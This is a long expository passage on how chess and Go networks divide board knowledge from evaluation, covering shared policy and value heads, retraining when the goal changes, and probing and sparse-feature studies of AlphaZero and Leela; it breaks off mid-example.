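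*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied the method to two more games under the name AlphaZero and added 0 as a third possible result, for draws. AlphaZero uses the same two heads for both players and always represents the board from the side of the player to move. Lees and Matiisen (2026) point out in *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut* that this suits symmetric games. In Tablut, however, one side tries to get its king to safety and the other tries to capture it. Their design gives attackers and defenders separate policy and value heads on a shared trunk, so the same layers have to support play toward two opposite aims.

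### Separate networks against a joint one

Silver and colleagues tested whether sharing the layers helps. They trained four networks on the same 2 million self-play games with the same loss. Two used AlphaGo's older convolutional design and two used the newer residual design, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. In each pair, one network had a shared trunk and the other had a full trunk for each head. The researchers then combined each network with AlphaGo Zero's search and gave it five seconds a move.

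Using one network for both policy and value made move prediction on professional games slightly less accurate but reduced the error in predicting those games' results. It also raised playing strength by about 600 Elo, roughly as much as switching to a residual design did.

Part of the gain comes from speed, because a joint network needs one pass where separate networks need two, so it can examine more positions in five seconds. Silver and colleagues think the more important reason is that the two tasks push the network towards "a common representation that supports multiple use cases". The match fixed the time, not the number of positions, so the 600 Elo gain includes both effects and they can't be separated from this result alone.

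Their experiments with human games support the second effect. A game has hundreds of positions but only one result, so a value network can lower its error by memorising who won each game. An earlier value network had an error of 0.19 on the games it trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The joint network's errors were 0.177 and 0.185. It could not do well on the policy task by memorising winners, because that task has a different answer for each position. Sharing does not explain the whole improvement, though, because the joint network was also deeper and was trained with the value error at only a hundredth of its usual weight.

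Sharing can also do harm, which may be why move prediction got worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when the value error dominates training, the shared layers may become good at predicting rewards but poor at choosing actions. The policy and the value can depend on different features of a position. In chess, if your opponent has just taken your queen, taking theirs back is usually the best move whether or not you are a rook behind elsewhere on the board, so the rook hardly matters to the policy even though it may decide the value.

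*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs an example in which a representation that is ideal for the value lacks the information needed to choose the best action. In that case, a shared trunk with too little capacity can omit this information. AlphaGo Zero's trunk was evidently large enough for the benefits of sharing to outweigh this problem.

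### What stays outside the network

The program surrounding AlphaGo Zero's network supplies the list of legal moves, so the network does not need to determine whether a move is legal. The program also produces the position that follows each move, ends the game after two passes or 722 moves, and counts the score. Silver and colleagues include these rules among the knowledge that someone would have to replace for the program to learn a different game.

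Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that rebuilt AlphaZero for chess, works the same way. Its policy head has an output for each of the more than 1,800 moves that could be legal in some position. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* explains that the search removes the illegal moves and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The network may well encode which moves are legal, but it would play just as well if it put half its probability on illegal ones.

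The world model that the search runs and the win condition are both still ordinary code. A programmer could quickly reverse the scoring, but the search would still evaluate unfinished games by the old goal, as in Shannon's program with the king's weight reversed.

Search makes AlphaGo Zero much stronger. Its larger network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with search.

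### Leela's transformer and its extra outputs

Leela originally used a convolutional trunk like AlphaZero's, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring squares. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) notes that information about a piece on h8 therefore needs at least seven layers to reach a1, although a bishop can travel that far in one move. The project has since switched to a transformer, in which any square can receive information from any other within one layer.

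*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which each of the 64 squares has its own list of numbers. At first, the list records what stands on the square now and what stood there in the previous seven positions. In every layer, two scores determine how much information one square takes from another. The first depends on the contents of the two squares. The second, called Geometric Attention Bias, depends on where they are and on a summary of the whole board. In one example, with a white rook on c1, the first score picks out important pieces and the second picks out squares a rook's move away. Added together, they pick out a pinned black knight on c5.

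In a related model that predicts human moves, the geometric scores for a given square stayed similar across positions, with an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.23 for the content scores. This design therefore seems to keep some knowledge of how pieces move separate. But the content scores also have to reflect which piece stands where, so they don't represent value alone, and the network adds the two kinds of score before it uses either.

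The policy head scores every pair of starting and destination squares. The value head averages over the 64 squares and returns the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Subtracting the probability of a loss from that of a win gives the old single value. Unlike that value, the three probabilities distinguish a certain draw from an even chance of winning or losing. They also let the engine change how much a draw counts without a new network, although they still reflect the old way of playing.

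The documentation of Leela Chess Zero lists a third head, which estimates how many moves are left in the game. The chance of winning can be close to 1 whether mate is three moves away or sixty, so the estimate of remaining moves gives the engine a better basis for choosing the faster win.

Monroe and colleagues also tested the policy and value heads separately, without a full search. One player chose the move with the highest policy probability. The other used the rules to try every legal move and chose the one that led to the position with the best value.

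| Network and player | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, policy | 2374 | 93.5% |
| Transformer, value | 2466 | 97.2% |
| Convolutional, policy | 2096 | 82.1% |
| Convolutional, value | 2168 | 92.5% |

The value player does better with both networks, but it looks one move ahead and runs the network about 20 times as often. The new trunk improved both players by nearly 300 points, so whatever the transformer learned better was useful for both choosing moves and judging positions.

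### KataGo's territory and score targets

KataGo, an open-source Go program, gives its trunk more to predict. A Go board has up to 361 points. Under the rules KataGo uses, a player scores one for each point they occupy or surround at the end, and White gets a bonus of typically 7.5 for moving second. Black therefore wins if

$$\sum_l o_l > 7.5$$

where $o_l$ is +1 if Black owns point $l$ at the end, −1 if White does, and 0 if neither does. AlphaGo Zero's value head learns only whether the inequality holds. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, added outputs for the owner of each point and for the final difference in score.

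KataGo might predict a win, then lose by three points because a group of its stones in the lower right corner dies. The result alone shows that the evaluation was too high, but not which part of the board was misjudged. The ownership target produces large errors in the corner and small ones elsewhere, so training can correct the evaluation of that corner. Wu suggests more generally that when a result is built up from smaller events, predicting those events as well will probably help.

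To measure the gain, Wu trained a version without the ownership and score targets. After about two days' worth of training, it had a rating of 1,139, compared with 1,329 for the full program, and it needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. Wu removed six techniques in turn, and removing this one had the largest effect. Another of the six was a target for predicting the opponent's reply. KataGo never uses this prediction when it plays, but training took 1.30 times as long without it.

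These experiments measure how much faster the program learned, but they don't establish whether more precise feedback fully explains the speedup. They show that learning to predict what will happen on the board improves a network trained to win. Ownership is closer to a plain fact than a value is, because the win condition enters only when someone adds up the points. Ownership still depends indirectly on the goal, because who ends up with a corner depends on how both sides play, and in the training games both sides play for territory.

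KataGo also shows that the two heads learn best from different data. The value head needs many games, since each supplies only one result, while the policy head needs long searches, because a short one rarely improves on the move probabilities it started with. KataGo therefore searches deeply on a random quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest, and trains only on the deeply searched positions. Training took 1.37 times as long with a fixed search length.

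### Where the heads go wrong in solved endgames

In most positions nobody knows the true value, so it is hard to tell which head is wrong. Endgame databases like Deep Blue's now give the true value of positions with up to seven pieces. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) used these databases to test a Leela network from before the switch to transformers. The test covered selected endgames with three or four pieces, including kings, and used every position in them where the choice of move could affect the result. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A move that only delayed a win counted as correct.

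Haque (2021), in a thesis also called *On the Road to Perfection?*, added a sample of 830,716 positions in which a queen and rook play against a queen. The error rates were:

| Simulations per move | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy head only) | 0.009% | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.003% | 0.09% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.03% |

The policy head is very accurate, but it doesn't seem to calculate these endings as a search would. Its error rate was highest in positions whose distance from mate is rare in that endgame, even when the mate was close. Search removed the mistakes near mate but left some further away. The result also depends on the network and the endgames. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) tested a later version of Leela, set to a rating of 2850, on a different selection of endgames with three to five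 pieces. Its policy made mistakes in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones.

Haque and colleagues also looked at positions where the two heads rank moves differently. In one, each side has a king and a queen, and Black can give check on g1, which wins, or on a1, which only draws. The policy head gives the drawing move a slightly higher probability than the winning move, 0.107 against 0.097. The value head gives the winning move 0.35 and the drawing move 0.01, and the search switches to the winning move after a few simulations.

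The opposite happens in a pawn ending. White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. Pushing the pawn to d4 wins, and moving the king to b3 draws. The policy head rates the push higher, by 0.356 to 0.348, but the value head rates the king move higher, by 0.146 to 0.105. With 1,600 simulations, the search follows the value head and chooses the drawing move. After the push, both pawns become queens, and White then wins Black's queen with a series of checks. The value stays near that of a draw until the search gets close to those checks, and Leela chooses the push only with about 2,700 simulations or more.

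In the selection formula, the policy's bonus for a move shrinks as the move receives more visits, and the average value increasingly determines the choice. A wrong policy therefore delays the search, but a wrong value can mislead it for longer if the network also misjudges the positions that follow. In one position from Haque's sample, the search favored a winning move for the first 36 simulations, then drawing moves until it had run more than 80,000.

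Haque did not measure the value head's accuracy over whole endgames, so these individual cases don't show which head is better overall. The two heads also worked from different internal activity, because the policy comes from running the network on the current position and the values come from running it on the positions after each move.

The gains from joint training and KataGo's extra targets show that shared layers use what they learn for one prediction to make another. The layers could do this whether or not they keep facts and evaluations in separate features, and playing strength and error rates can't show whether the features are separate.

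## What must be relearned when the goal changes

Engine developers sometimes change their programs' goal, and how much work this takes is a practical test of whether knowledge and evaluation are functionally separate. Some changes need one new number in a settings file, while others need hours or days of training.

### The worth of a draw

If Leela's value head gives a win, a draw and a loss the probabilities $W$, $D$ and $L$, and a draw is worth $d$, the search can score a position as

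$$W - L + d\,D$$

Suppose the engine has to choose between two lines of play:

| | Line A | Line B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of win, draw, loss | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 |
| Score if a draw is worth 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Score if a draw is worth −0.5 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

With the usual scoring, the engine picks A, which rarely loses. If a draw is worth −0.5, it picks B. The choice changes when the value of a draw, $d$, is −1/3, and the network's weights stay the same.

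The probabilities, however, come from games between players with the old preference. A player who dislikes draws would avoid repeating moves and take more risks. Suppose this turns half the draws in each line into wins and losses in equal numbers. The win, draw and loss probabilities are then 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 for line A, and 0.475, 0.15 and 0.375 for line B. With a draw still worth −0.5, A scores 0.05 and B scores 0.025, so A is the better choice after all.

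Leela's developers added a setting for $d$ in March 2020, partly for Armageddon games, in which a draw counts as a win for Black. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023), the setting worked less well than they had hoped. It hardly changed which openings the engine chose, and White had too little chance of winning Armageddon games between strong modern engines. The outdated probabilities and the policy head may each partly explain why the openings hardly changed. The setting doesn't affect the policy head, which still steers the search towards the old openings. The developers also tried the compute-intensive solution, a training run that consisted only of Armageddon games.

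### Points and komi in KataGo

KataGo can play for a large win as well as for a win. Wu gives a game that ends with a lead of $x$ points (negative for a loss) the utility

$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second grows with the lead but never exceeds $c$, the weight on points. Here $b$ is the width of the board and $x_0$ is the lead the network predicts when the search begins, so extra points count most when the lead is near $x_0$.

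Suppose that on a 19×19 board with $x_0 = 0$, one line of play is certain to win by half a point, and another wins by 19 points 95% of the time and loses by 19 points otherwise. If $c$ is 0, the lines are worth 1 and 0.90, so the engine chooses the certain win. If $c$ is 0.5, they are worth about 1.01 and 1.125, so it chooses the riskier line. Changing $c$ requires little relearning because the network already predicts the final score.

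The network also receives some of the rules as inputs. One is komi, the bonus White gets for moving second. Komi is part of the win condition, since the same final board can be a win for Black with a komi of 5.5 and a loss with 7.5. Other inputs concern which moves are legal, and they give the rule against repeating positions and whether a player may make a move that kills their own stones.

KataGo can use these inputs because its training games varied them. Wu drew komi from a bell curve around 7, with a standard deviation of 1 in 95% of games and 10 in the rest, and chose the other rules at random. The same weights therefore work for many goals, and users can change the rules with a command while the program is running. This only works for rules the network was trained on. According to KataGo's *Analysis Engine*, some older networks don't support every option, and users who choose an unsupported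 one get a warning. Users also can't set the opposite goal this way, because no komi value rewards having less territory.

A network may also fail to use an input correctly in situations where that input rarely matters. According to KataGo's documentation, the network apparently has trouble with the difference between Japanese and Chinese rules in seki, rare positions in which neither side can safely capture the other's stones. Changing the board size caused less trouble. A network trained on boards from 7×7 to 19×19 played at a high level on boards more than 20 points wide without further training. Local fights work the same way on a board of any size, so most of what the network had learned still applied.

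### Contempt and odds networks

A value can also become inaccurate when the opponent changes. In 2023 Leela's developers added a setting called contempt, which adjusts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss to the difference in rating between the players. The rules and the win condition stay the same, but the assumption about how play will continue changes, which is the $\pi$ in the definition of a value. Contempt doesn't affect the policy head, so the Leela Chess Zero project advises searching at least 10,000 positions to get the intended result.

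The developers used contempt for odds games, in which Leela starts without one or more of its pieces to give a human a chance. An engine that assumes perfect replies rates nearly every move in such a position as losing, whereas one that assumes mistakes can search for moves that make them likely. With standard networks this worked for a missing knight, but play got worse as more pieces were missing. Missing bishops caused the most trouble. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the network "seemed to hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected the pawn weaknesses that their absence created. Ordinary training games presumably contain few such positions.

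The developers solved this by training existing Leela networks further on knight-odds games, in which the old version with contempt played against an engine that imitates strong humans (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). The new network then played 18 games without one of its knights against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, winning 14, drawing 2 and losing 2.

The new networks needed no contempt setting and found reasonable moves with less search. But training had built the assumption about the opponent into their weights. White was always the stronger player in the training games, so Leela can give odds as Black only with a special version of the program that swaps the colours before running the network.

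Some of the new learning carried over to other handicaps. The bot that gives a queen for a knight uses a network trained for rook odds. It scored over 86% in its first 300 fast games, mostly against international masters, in a challenge described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, eventually beat it 20 to 14. The quality of the starting network seems to matter too. The queen-odds bot gained about 50 Elo against other bots when it switched to a network based on a larger Leela model, according to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a thread on the TalkChess forum.

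Odds play changes neither the goal nor the legal moves, yet retraining for it was still worthwhile. Needing retraining therefore does not by itself show that a network has mixed its knowledge with its goal. The network may have trained on the wrong positions or against the wrong opponents.

### Chess variants

Fairy-Stockfish, a version of Stockfish for chess variants, can read a game's rules from a configuration file, including the board, how the pieces move, and whether checkmate and stalemate count as wins, losses, or draws. Changing one line can turn stalemate, normally a draw, into a win. The move generator and the search use the new rules immediately, so the program finds any forced win that is close enough for the search to reach. Its evaluation adapts less easily, and the project offers separately trained NNUE networks for many variants.

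AlphaZero-style programs usually get a new network for each variant. Algeskog, Erngård and colleagues (2024), in *A Self-Trained Engine for a Chess-variant*, trained one for antichess, in which a player wins by losing all their pieces or having none that can move. Andersson, Hammerlid and colleagues (2025), in *A Self-Trained Engine for Atomic Chess*, did the same for a game in which captures also destroy nearby pieces. Bratt, Carlberg and colleagues (2026) trained an engine for crazyhouse, where players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own.

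Antichess reverses the goal of chess and also changes the rules for moves. Players must capture whenever they can, there is no check, and the king is an ordinary piece that the opponent can take. Forced captures are important because they let a player make the opponent take pieces. If a chess network failed at antichess, the cause could be the new goal, the new move rules or both.

Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, provide a cleaner comparison. They trained AlphaZero from random weights for ordinary chess and for nine variants, each with one main rule change. In one variant, stalemate is a win for the player who forces it. This changes only the win condition. The other eight change the legal moves. The table gives four of the nine:

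| Variant | What changes | Difference in opening play | Value of a queen in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | | | 9.5 |
| Stalemate wins | Win condition | 2.59 | 8.96 |
| Players may capture their own pieces | Legal moves | 5.24 | 9.42 |
| Pawns may always advance two squares | Legal moves | 11.89 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may also move sideways | Legal moves | 24.23 | 5.92 |

To measure the difference in opening play, the researchers sampled openings from the policy head of the ordinary chess network. They then averaged

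$$\log \frac{p(\text{opening})}{q(\text{opening})}$$

where $p$ is the probability the ordinary network gives to the opening and $q$ is the probability the variant's network gives to it. A result of 2.59 means that the ordinary network typically considered an opening about 13 times as likely as the stalemate network did. For sideways pawns, the factor is about 33 billion. Part of any difference may be chance, since two training runs with identical rules would also differ somewhat.

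The new win condition changed the openings least. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who studied the games for the paper, found that it mainly affects certain endgames. An agent trained for the old goal may therefore have little to relearn if the new goal changes the best move in only a few positions.

It is unclear how little a chess network would have to relearn when the goal changes, because Tomašev and colleagues reused the training method, network design and settings but none of the weights. They wanted to know how each variant plays, so they did not test how much of a chess network could be reused.

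### Hex with the goal reversed

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. In misère Hex, the player who makes the connection loses. The legal moves are the same, and only the goal is reversed.

Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, tested whether networks trained on ordinary Hex could play misère Hex. They used Ludii, a program with the rules of more than 500 games and an option that switches Hex to its misère version. Ludii supplies the legal moves and decides who has won. They trained each network for 20 hours in the style of AlphaZero, then had it play 300 games of misère Hex on an 11×11 board against a network trained for that game. They repeated the test after training the Hex networks on misère Hex for 20 more hours, starting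 once from all the old weights and once with the final layers reset to random values.

| Board used for ordinary Hex | Score with no further training | After 20 more hours | After 20 more hours, final layers reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 0% | 56.7% | 87.3% |
| 9×9 | 0% | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| 11×11 | 0% | 98.3% | 93.0% |
| 13×13 | 0% | 57.3% | 73.3% |
| 19×19 | 0% | 3.3% | 0.7% |

Without further training, the Hex networks lost every game under the opposite goal, even though their search used the correct rules and detected the new losing positions when it reached them. The 11×11 network handled larger boards better than it handled the opposite goal on its original board. It won every game of ordinary Hex on the 13×13 and 19×19 boards against networks trained on those boards, although those opponents had received fewer training updates because games on large boards take longer.

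After further training, the 11×11 network won almost every game, which suggests that much of what it had learned about Hex was still useful. Both versions of the game depend on which stones are connected and which connections a player can force. Resetting the final layers did little harm, so most of the benefit seems to have come from earlier layers.

However, the comparison favours the transferred networks, because they trained for 40 hours in total and their opponents for only 20. In the other direction, a misère network retrained for ordinary 11×11 Hex scored only 45.3%, despite the same extra training time. One possible reason for the difference is that 20 hours was enough to learn ordinary Hex well but not misère Hex, which would make the misère opponents easier to beat.

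Retraining from old weights can also be worse than starting from random ones. The network from the 19×19 board scored almost nothing after retraining. A bad inherited policy produces bad training games, which the network then learns from, so Soemers and colleagues reset the final layers. Resetting them helped the 7×7 and 13×13 networks but not the 19×19 one.

Diagonal Hex is played like Hex, except that only a diagonal kind of connection counts. A network trained on this game and retrained for ordinary Hex on the same 11×11 board scored 6.3%. A new goal that depends on different facts may be harder to learn than the exact opposite of the old one. The researchers also suggest that the value head had trouble because draws are common in some versions of diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex. But a second set of runs gave 42.3% for the same pair of games. The only intended change was to make the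 networks the same size, which they already were for these two games, so single results in these experiments can vary a great deal by chance.

None of these projects retrained only the value head for a reversed goal. When Soemers and colleagues reset the final layers, training could still change every other layer, so the result doesn't show that the old trunk already contained what misère Hex requires. To test that, one could freeze the trunk of a Hex network and train a new value head on the results of misère games. If the new head predicted those results nearly as well as a network trained on misère Hex from the beginning, the trunk would already contain most of the necessary facts. Training the same head on a frozen trunk with random weights would show how much the head can learn by itself. To play well, the engine would probably also need a new policy head, because the old one would keep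 suggesting moves that complete the connection.

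## Board facts and evaluation inside chess networks

A trunk could separate facts about the board from judgements of their worth by representing the facts in earlier layers and the judgements in later ones, or by representing both in the same layer as different features. Researchers have looked for such patterns in chess networks, first with probes and more recently by breaking the computation into small features that they can switch off or copy.

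### Probing AlphaZero for chess concepts

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero on chess for a million steps and saved copies of the network along the way. They then trained probes on every layer of its trunk. Each of the 20 layers produces 16,384 numbers for a position. For a layer's activity $z_n$ on position $n$, the probe computes $w \cdot z_n + b$ and tries to match $c_n$, the correct value of some chess concept. The researchers chose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise

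$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w\cdot z_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\left(|b| + \sum_i |w_i|\right)$$

The first part is the average squared error. The second is a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small part of the activity and can't compute a complicated concept by itself. The researchers trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score of 0 means the probe does no better than always predicting the average.

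The network's input already contains every fact about the position, so a layer can only make a fact easier to read. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained the same probes on the raw input for comparison. Many concepts were easier to read from the trunk than from the input, which shows that the network partly computes them.

Many of the concepts came from the hand-written evaluation of Stockfish 8, including material, mobility, king safety, threats and the total score. The researchers wrote another 116, such as whether a fork or a pin is on the board. By 64,000 training steps, a probe on the tenth layer scored above 0.75 at predicting Stockfish's total evaluation.

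This doesn't show that AlphaZero keeps facts and evaluation apart, because the probe's target is itself an evaluation. Stockfish's term for threats, for example, combines the attacks on the board with the points that programmers gave to each. If a probe predicts this term badly, the network may not compute the attacks, or it may compute them and weigh them differently. Probes accurately predicted whether a player can capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent threatens mate in one move, which are closer to plain facts.

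The largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score also show how much the probe's accuracy depends on which score it is trained to predict. In 12 of the worst cases, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such a capture because its search will find it. AlphaZero's search doesn't automatically look further in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for more of the tactics. The errors therefore seem to arise because the two programs divide the work differently between evaluation and search, much as Shannon had to divide it by hand.

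### Which layers hold what

AlphaZero's early layers compute how pieces can move. McGrath and colleagues also split the network's activity into recurring patterns without choosing concepts to look for in advance. One pattern in the first layer marked diagonal moves of up to three squares. Longer moves appeared only in later layers because the convolutional design limits how far information can travel across the board in each layer. A pattern in the third layer counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square.

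In well-trained copies, the probe scores for threats and for imbalance (Stockfish's adjustment for particular combinations of pieces) peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. The later layers may use these quantities to compute a move or a value and then discard them, or they may keep them in a form that a linear probe can't read.

But the deeper layers still hold facts about the board as well as judgements. One of the 16,384 numbers responded to a pair of opposing pawns in the centre in all 20 layers. Probe accuracy kept rising with depth for the mate threat and for the difference in material, even when the researchers measured material by just counting pieces. The input shows where each piece is, but a probe with few weights can't add them all up, so the network must have computed something like the total and stored it compactly. That total is both a fact about the board and the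 most important term in most evaluations, and probing can't show which role it plays in the network.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found that human strategic concepts were harder to detect in the later layers of a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. The model's input is a string of characters describing the position, followed by a move. The researchers probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of 18 for six strategic themes, such as control of the centre and knight outposts. In the early layers, their best method detected well-defined themes with about 80 to 85% accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy was typically between 50 and 65%, when guessing would give about 50%. They conclude that the late layers represent positions in ways alien to humans.

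The evidence for that claim is weaker than it looks. Two of the three methods read only the activity at the last token, where the network scores the move, so they would miss anything stored at the other 78. The third reads all 79 tokens, but it combines them using a single set of weights and did worst on every theme in ordinary chess. The themes are also human explanations of why a move is good. If they become hard to read from the network's activity, the network may have stopped using them or combined them into a judgement that players have no name for. In either case, it could still have its facts about the board.

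Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, which shuffles the starting places of the pieces behind the pawns. Accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4%, and they attribute such drops to memorised patterns in the network. However, the probes were trained only on ordinary chess, so the probes, rather than the network, may have failed to generalise. Probes trained only on Chess960 were often even less accurate, but they had only 40 positions per theme to learn from.

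### Piece values from the value head

To find out which concepts AlphaZero's evaluation depends on, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the output of the value head from the position. For piece values they used the formula

$$\hat v = \tanh\left(w_P\,\Delta P + w_N\,\Delta N + w_B\,\Delta B + w_R\,\Delta R + w_Q\,\Delta Q + b\right)$$

where each $\Delta$ is the player's number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks or queens minus the opponent's. The function tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1, like the value head's own last step. They fitted the weights separately for each saved copy of the network. After about 128,000 training steps, the weights had moved close to the standard piece values that Shannon used.

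A similar formula with Stockfish's broader concepts shows the order in which they began to predict the value output. Material came first, at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000 steps, when probes also began to find many concepts in the trunk. Vladimir Kramnik compared games between the copies before he saw these measurements. He thought the 16,000-step copy had only a crude grasp of material and the 32,000-step copy had a solid one.

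The number of pieces each side has was readable at every layer and at every stage of training, even during the thousands of early steps when material had little influence on the value. A probe on copies of the network from that period would have found the piece counts without showing that the evaluation hardly used them.

The formula uses only the piece counts and the network's final output, so it would give the same weights for any network with the same outputs, regardless of how it worked inside. It shows that AlphaZero rates positions roughly as if a queen were worth nine pawns, but not that the number nine, or anything like it, is stored somewhere a programmer could edit. The weights also depend on the rules for moving pieces as well as the goal, since a queen is worth much less in the variant where pawns can move sideways.

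### Concepts taught to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for directions in AlphaZero's activity that human players had not already named. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rejected. For each pair, they looked for a direction $v$, with as few nonzero entries as possible, such that

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

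at every step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activity in the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ its activity in the rejected one. A direction that passes this test could stand for a plan, such as gaining space, or for something that the preferred line increases along the way.

The researchers tested whether each direction's concept could be taught to an earlier copy of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves in positions showing the concept. They trained the copy on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because the directions fitted activity from human games as well as they fitted activity from AlphaZero's own games.

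Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0 to 42%, 33 to 58%, 25 to 42% and 38 to 44%. Each round had 12 or 16 puzzles, so the players found five, three, two and one more of AlphaZero's moves than before. All four saw the solutions, so there was no control group for measuring how much they would have improved from practice alone.

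The grandmasters' results suggest that some of what the network has learned is useful to people, but the method was not designed to separate knowledge from evaluation. It selects whatever distinguishes lines the search rates highly from lines it doesn't. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn move that would later weaken the black king. This involves predicting Black's reply and judging that the weakness is worth having, and the direction may represent both.

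Schut and colleagues also ran a simpler and more direct test of where the facts are. They used labelled positions to find a direction for each kind of piece, then checked how often the direction ranked new positions correctly. It did so 99% of the time in the last layer of the trunk and in the policy head, and 98% and 95% of the time in two layers of the value head. The value head, which produces the evaluation, therefore still carries facts about which pieces are on the board, so cutting the network where the heads begin would not leave all the facts on one side.

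To check whether the network uses such directions, the researchers added some of them to its activity. They tested it on puzzles grouped by strategic theme, such as vacating a square for another piece. Strengthening the direction for a theme made the policy head solve more of that theme's puzzles, and directions that had ranked positions more accurately helped more. The researchers measured only the choice of move, not the effect on the value estimate.

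### Leela's computation in sparse features

Probes can find only what researchers think to test for. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, instead split the computation of BT4, a Leela network, into parts and then tried to work out what the parts did. They studied how BT4 chooses moves without search. The network has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and a list of 1,024 numbers for each of the 64 squares.

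Each layer does its work in two steps. An attention step passes information between squares, and a second step processes each square's list by itself. Because single neurons usually mix features, Lin and colleagues trained a replacement for each step that gives nearly the same output but uses only a few features at a time. For the second step, the replacement computes

$$z = \text{Top-}K(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat y = W_D z + b_D$$

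where $x$ is the list of numbers going in and $\hat y$ is the imitation of what comes out. The matrix $W_E$ calculates how strongly each of 16,384 features is present. Top-$K$ keeps the 30 strongest and sets the others to zero, and $W_D$ adds up what those 30 contribute. Because so few features are active on any square, each one has to do a more specific job. The replacement for the attention step also has 16,384 features, and for each one the researchers can see which squares its information came from.

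The replacements copy the original outputs imperfectly, accounting for more than 60% of the variation at every step. But their features were much easier to understand than neurons. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature or neuron responded to the same thing. On a scale from 1 to 5, features from the second step averaged 4.15 and neurons averaged 2.05.

Lin and colleagues then wrote rules for what some features seemed to mean and tested them against when the features were active. In the table, precision is how often the rule was true on squares where the feature was active, and recall is how often the feature was active on squares where the rule was true.

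| What the feature marks | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| One of the player's own pawns | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Squares an opponent's rook defends along its row | 0 | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Squares the player's bishop can reach | 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Squares where the player's queen or rook can give check | 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| The destination of the network's preferred move | 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |
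| Every square, if the predicted value is above 0.8 | 14 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| Every square, if the predicted value is below −0.8 | 14 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

The features for high and low value are the most direct sign so far that an evaluation can have features of its own, in the same layers as other information. The table also seems to show a progression from facts in the early layers to judgements in the later ones, but the researchers chose these examples, and their full list has only 21 of about 490,000 features. That list includes a layer 1 feature for mating threats by the opponent's queen, so information that matters greatly for the result appears early too. Thousands of other features in the middle layers could also contribute to evaluation.

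The labels for the two value features are also uncertain. A feature that marked a large material lead would often pass the test for high value, because a player with an extra queen usually wins. Both features also concern nearly decided positions. In an ordinary middlegame, where the network has to distinguish a value of 0.1 from one of 0.3, the evaluation must depend on something else.

### Making a pawn look defended

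Lin and colleagues changed the network's activity to see which features affect its moves. In their main example, White can mate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, which a bishop on d3 protects there. Black's rook on f7 can't recapture because Black's own knight on g7 blocks it. The network gives the mating move a probability of only 28.75%, lower than the probability it gives a pawn capture on g7.

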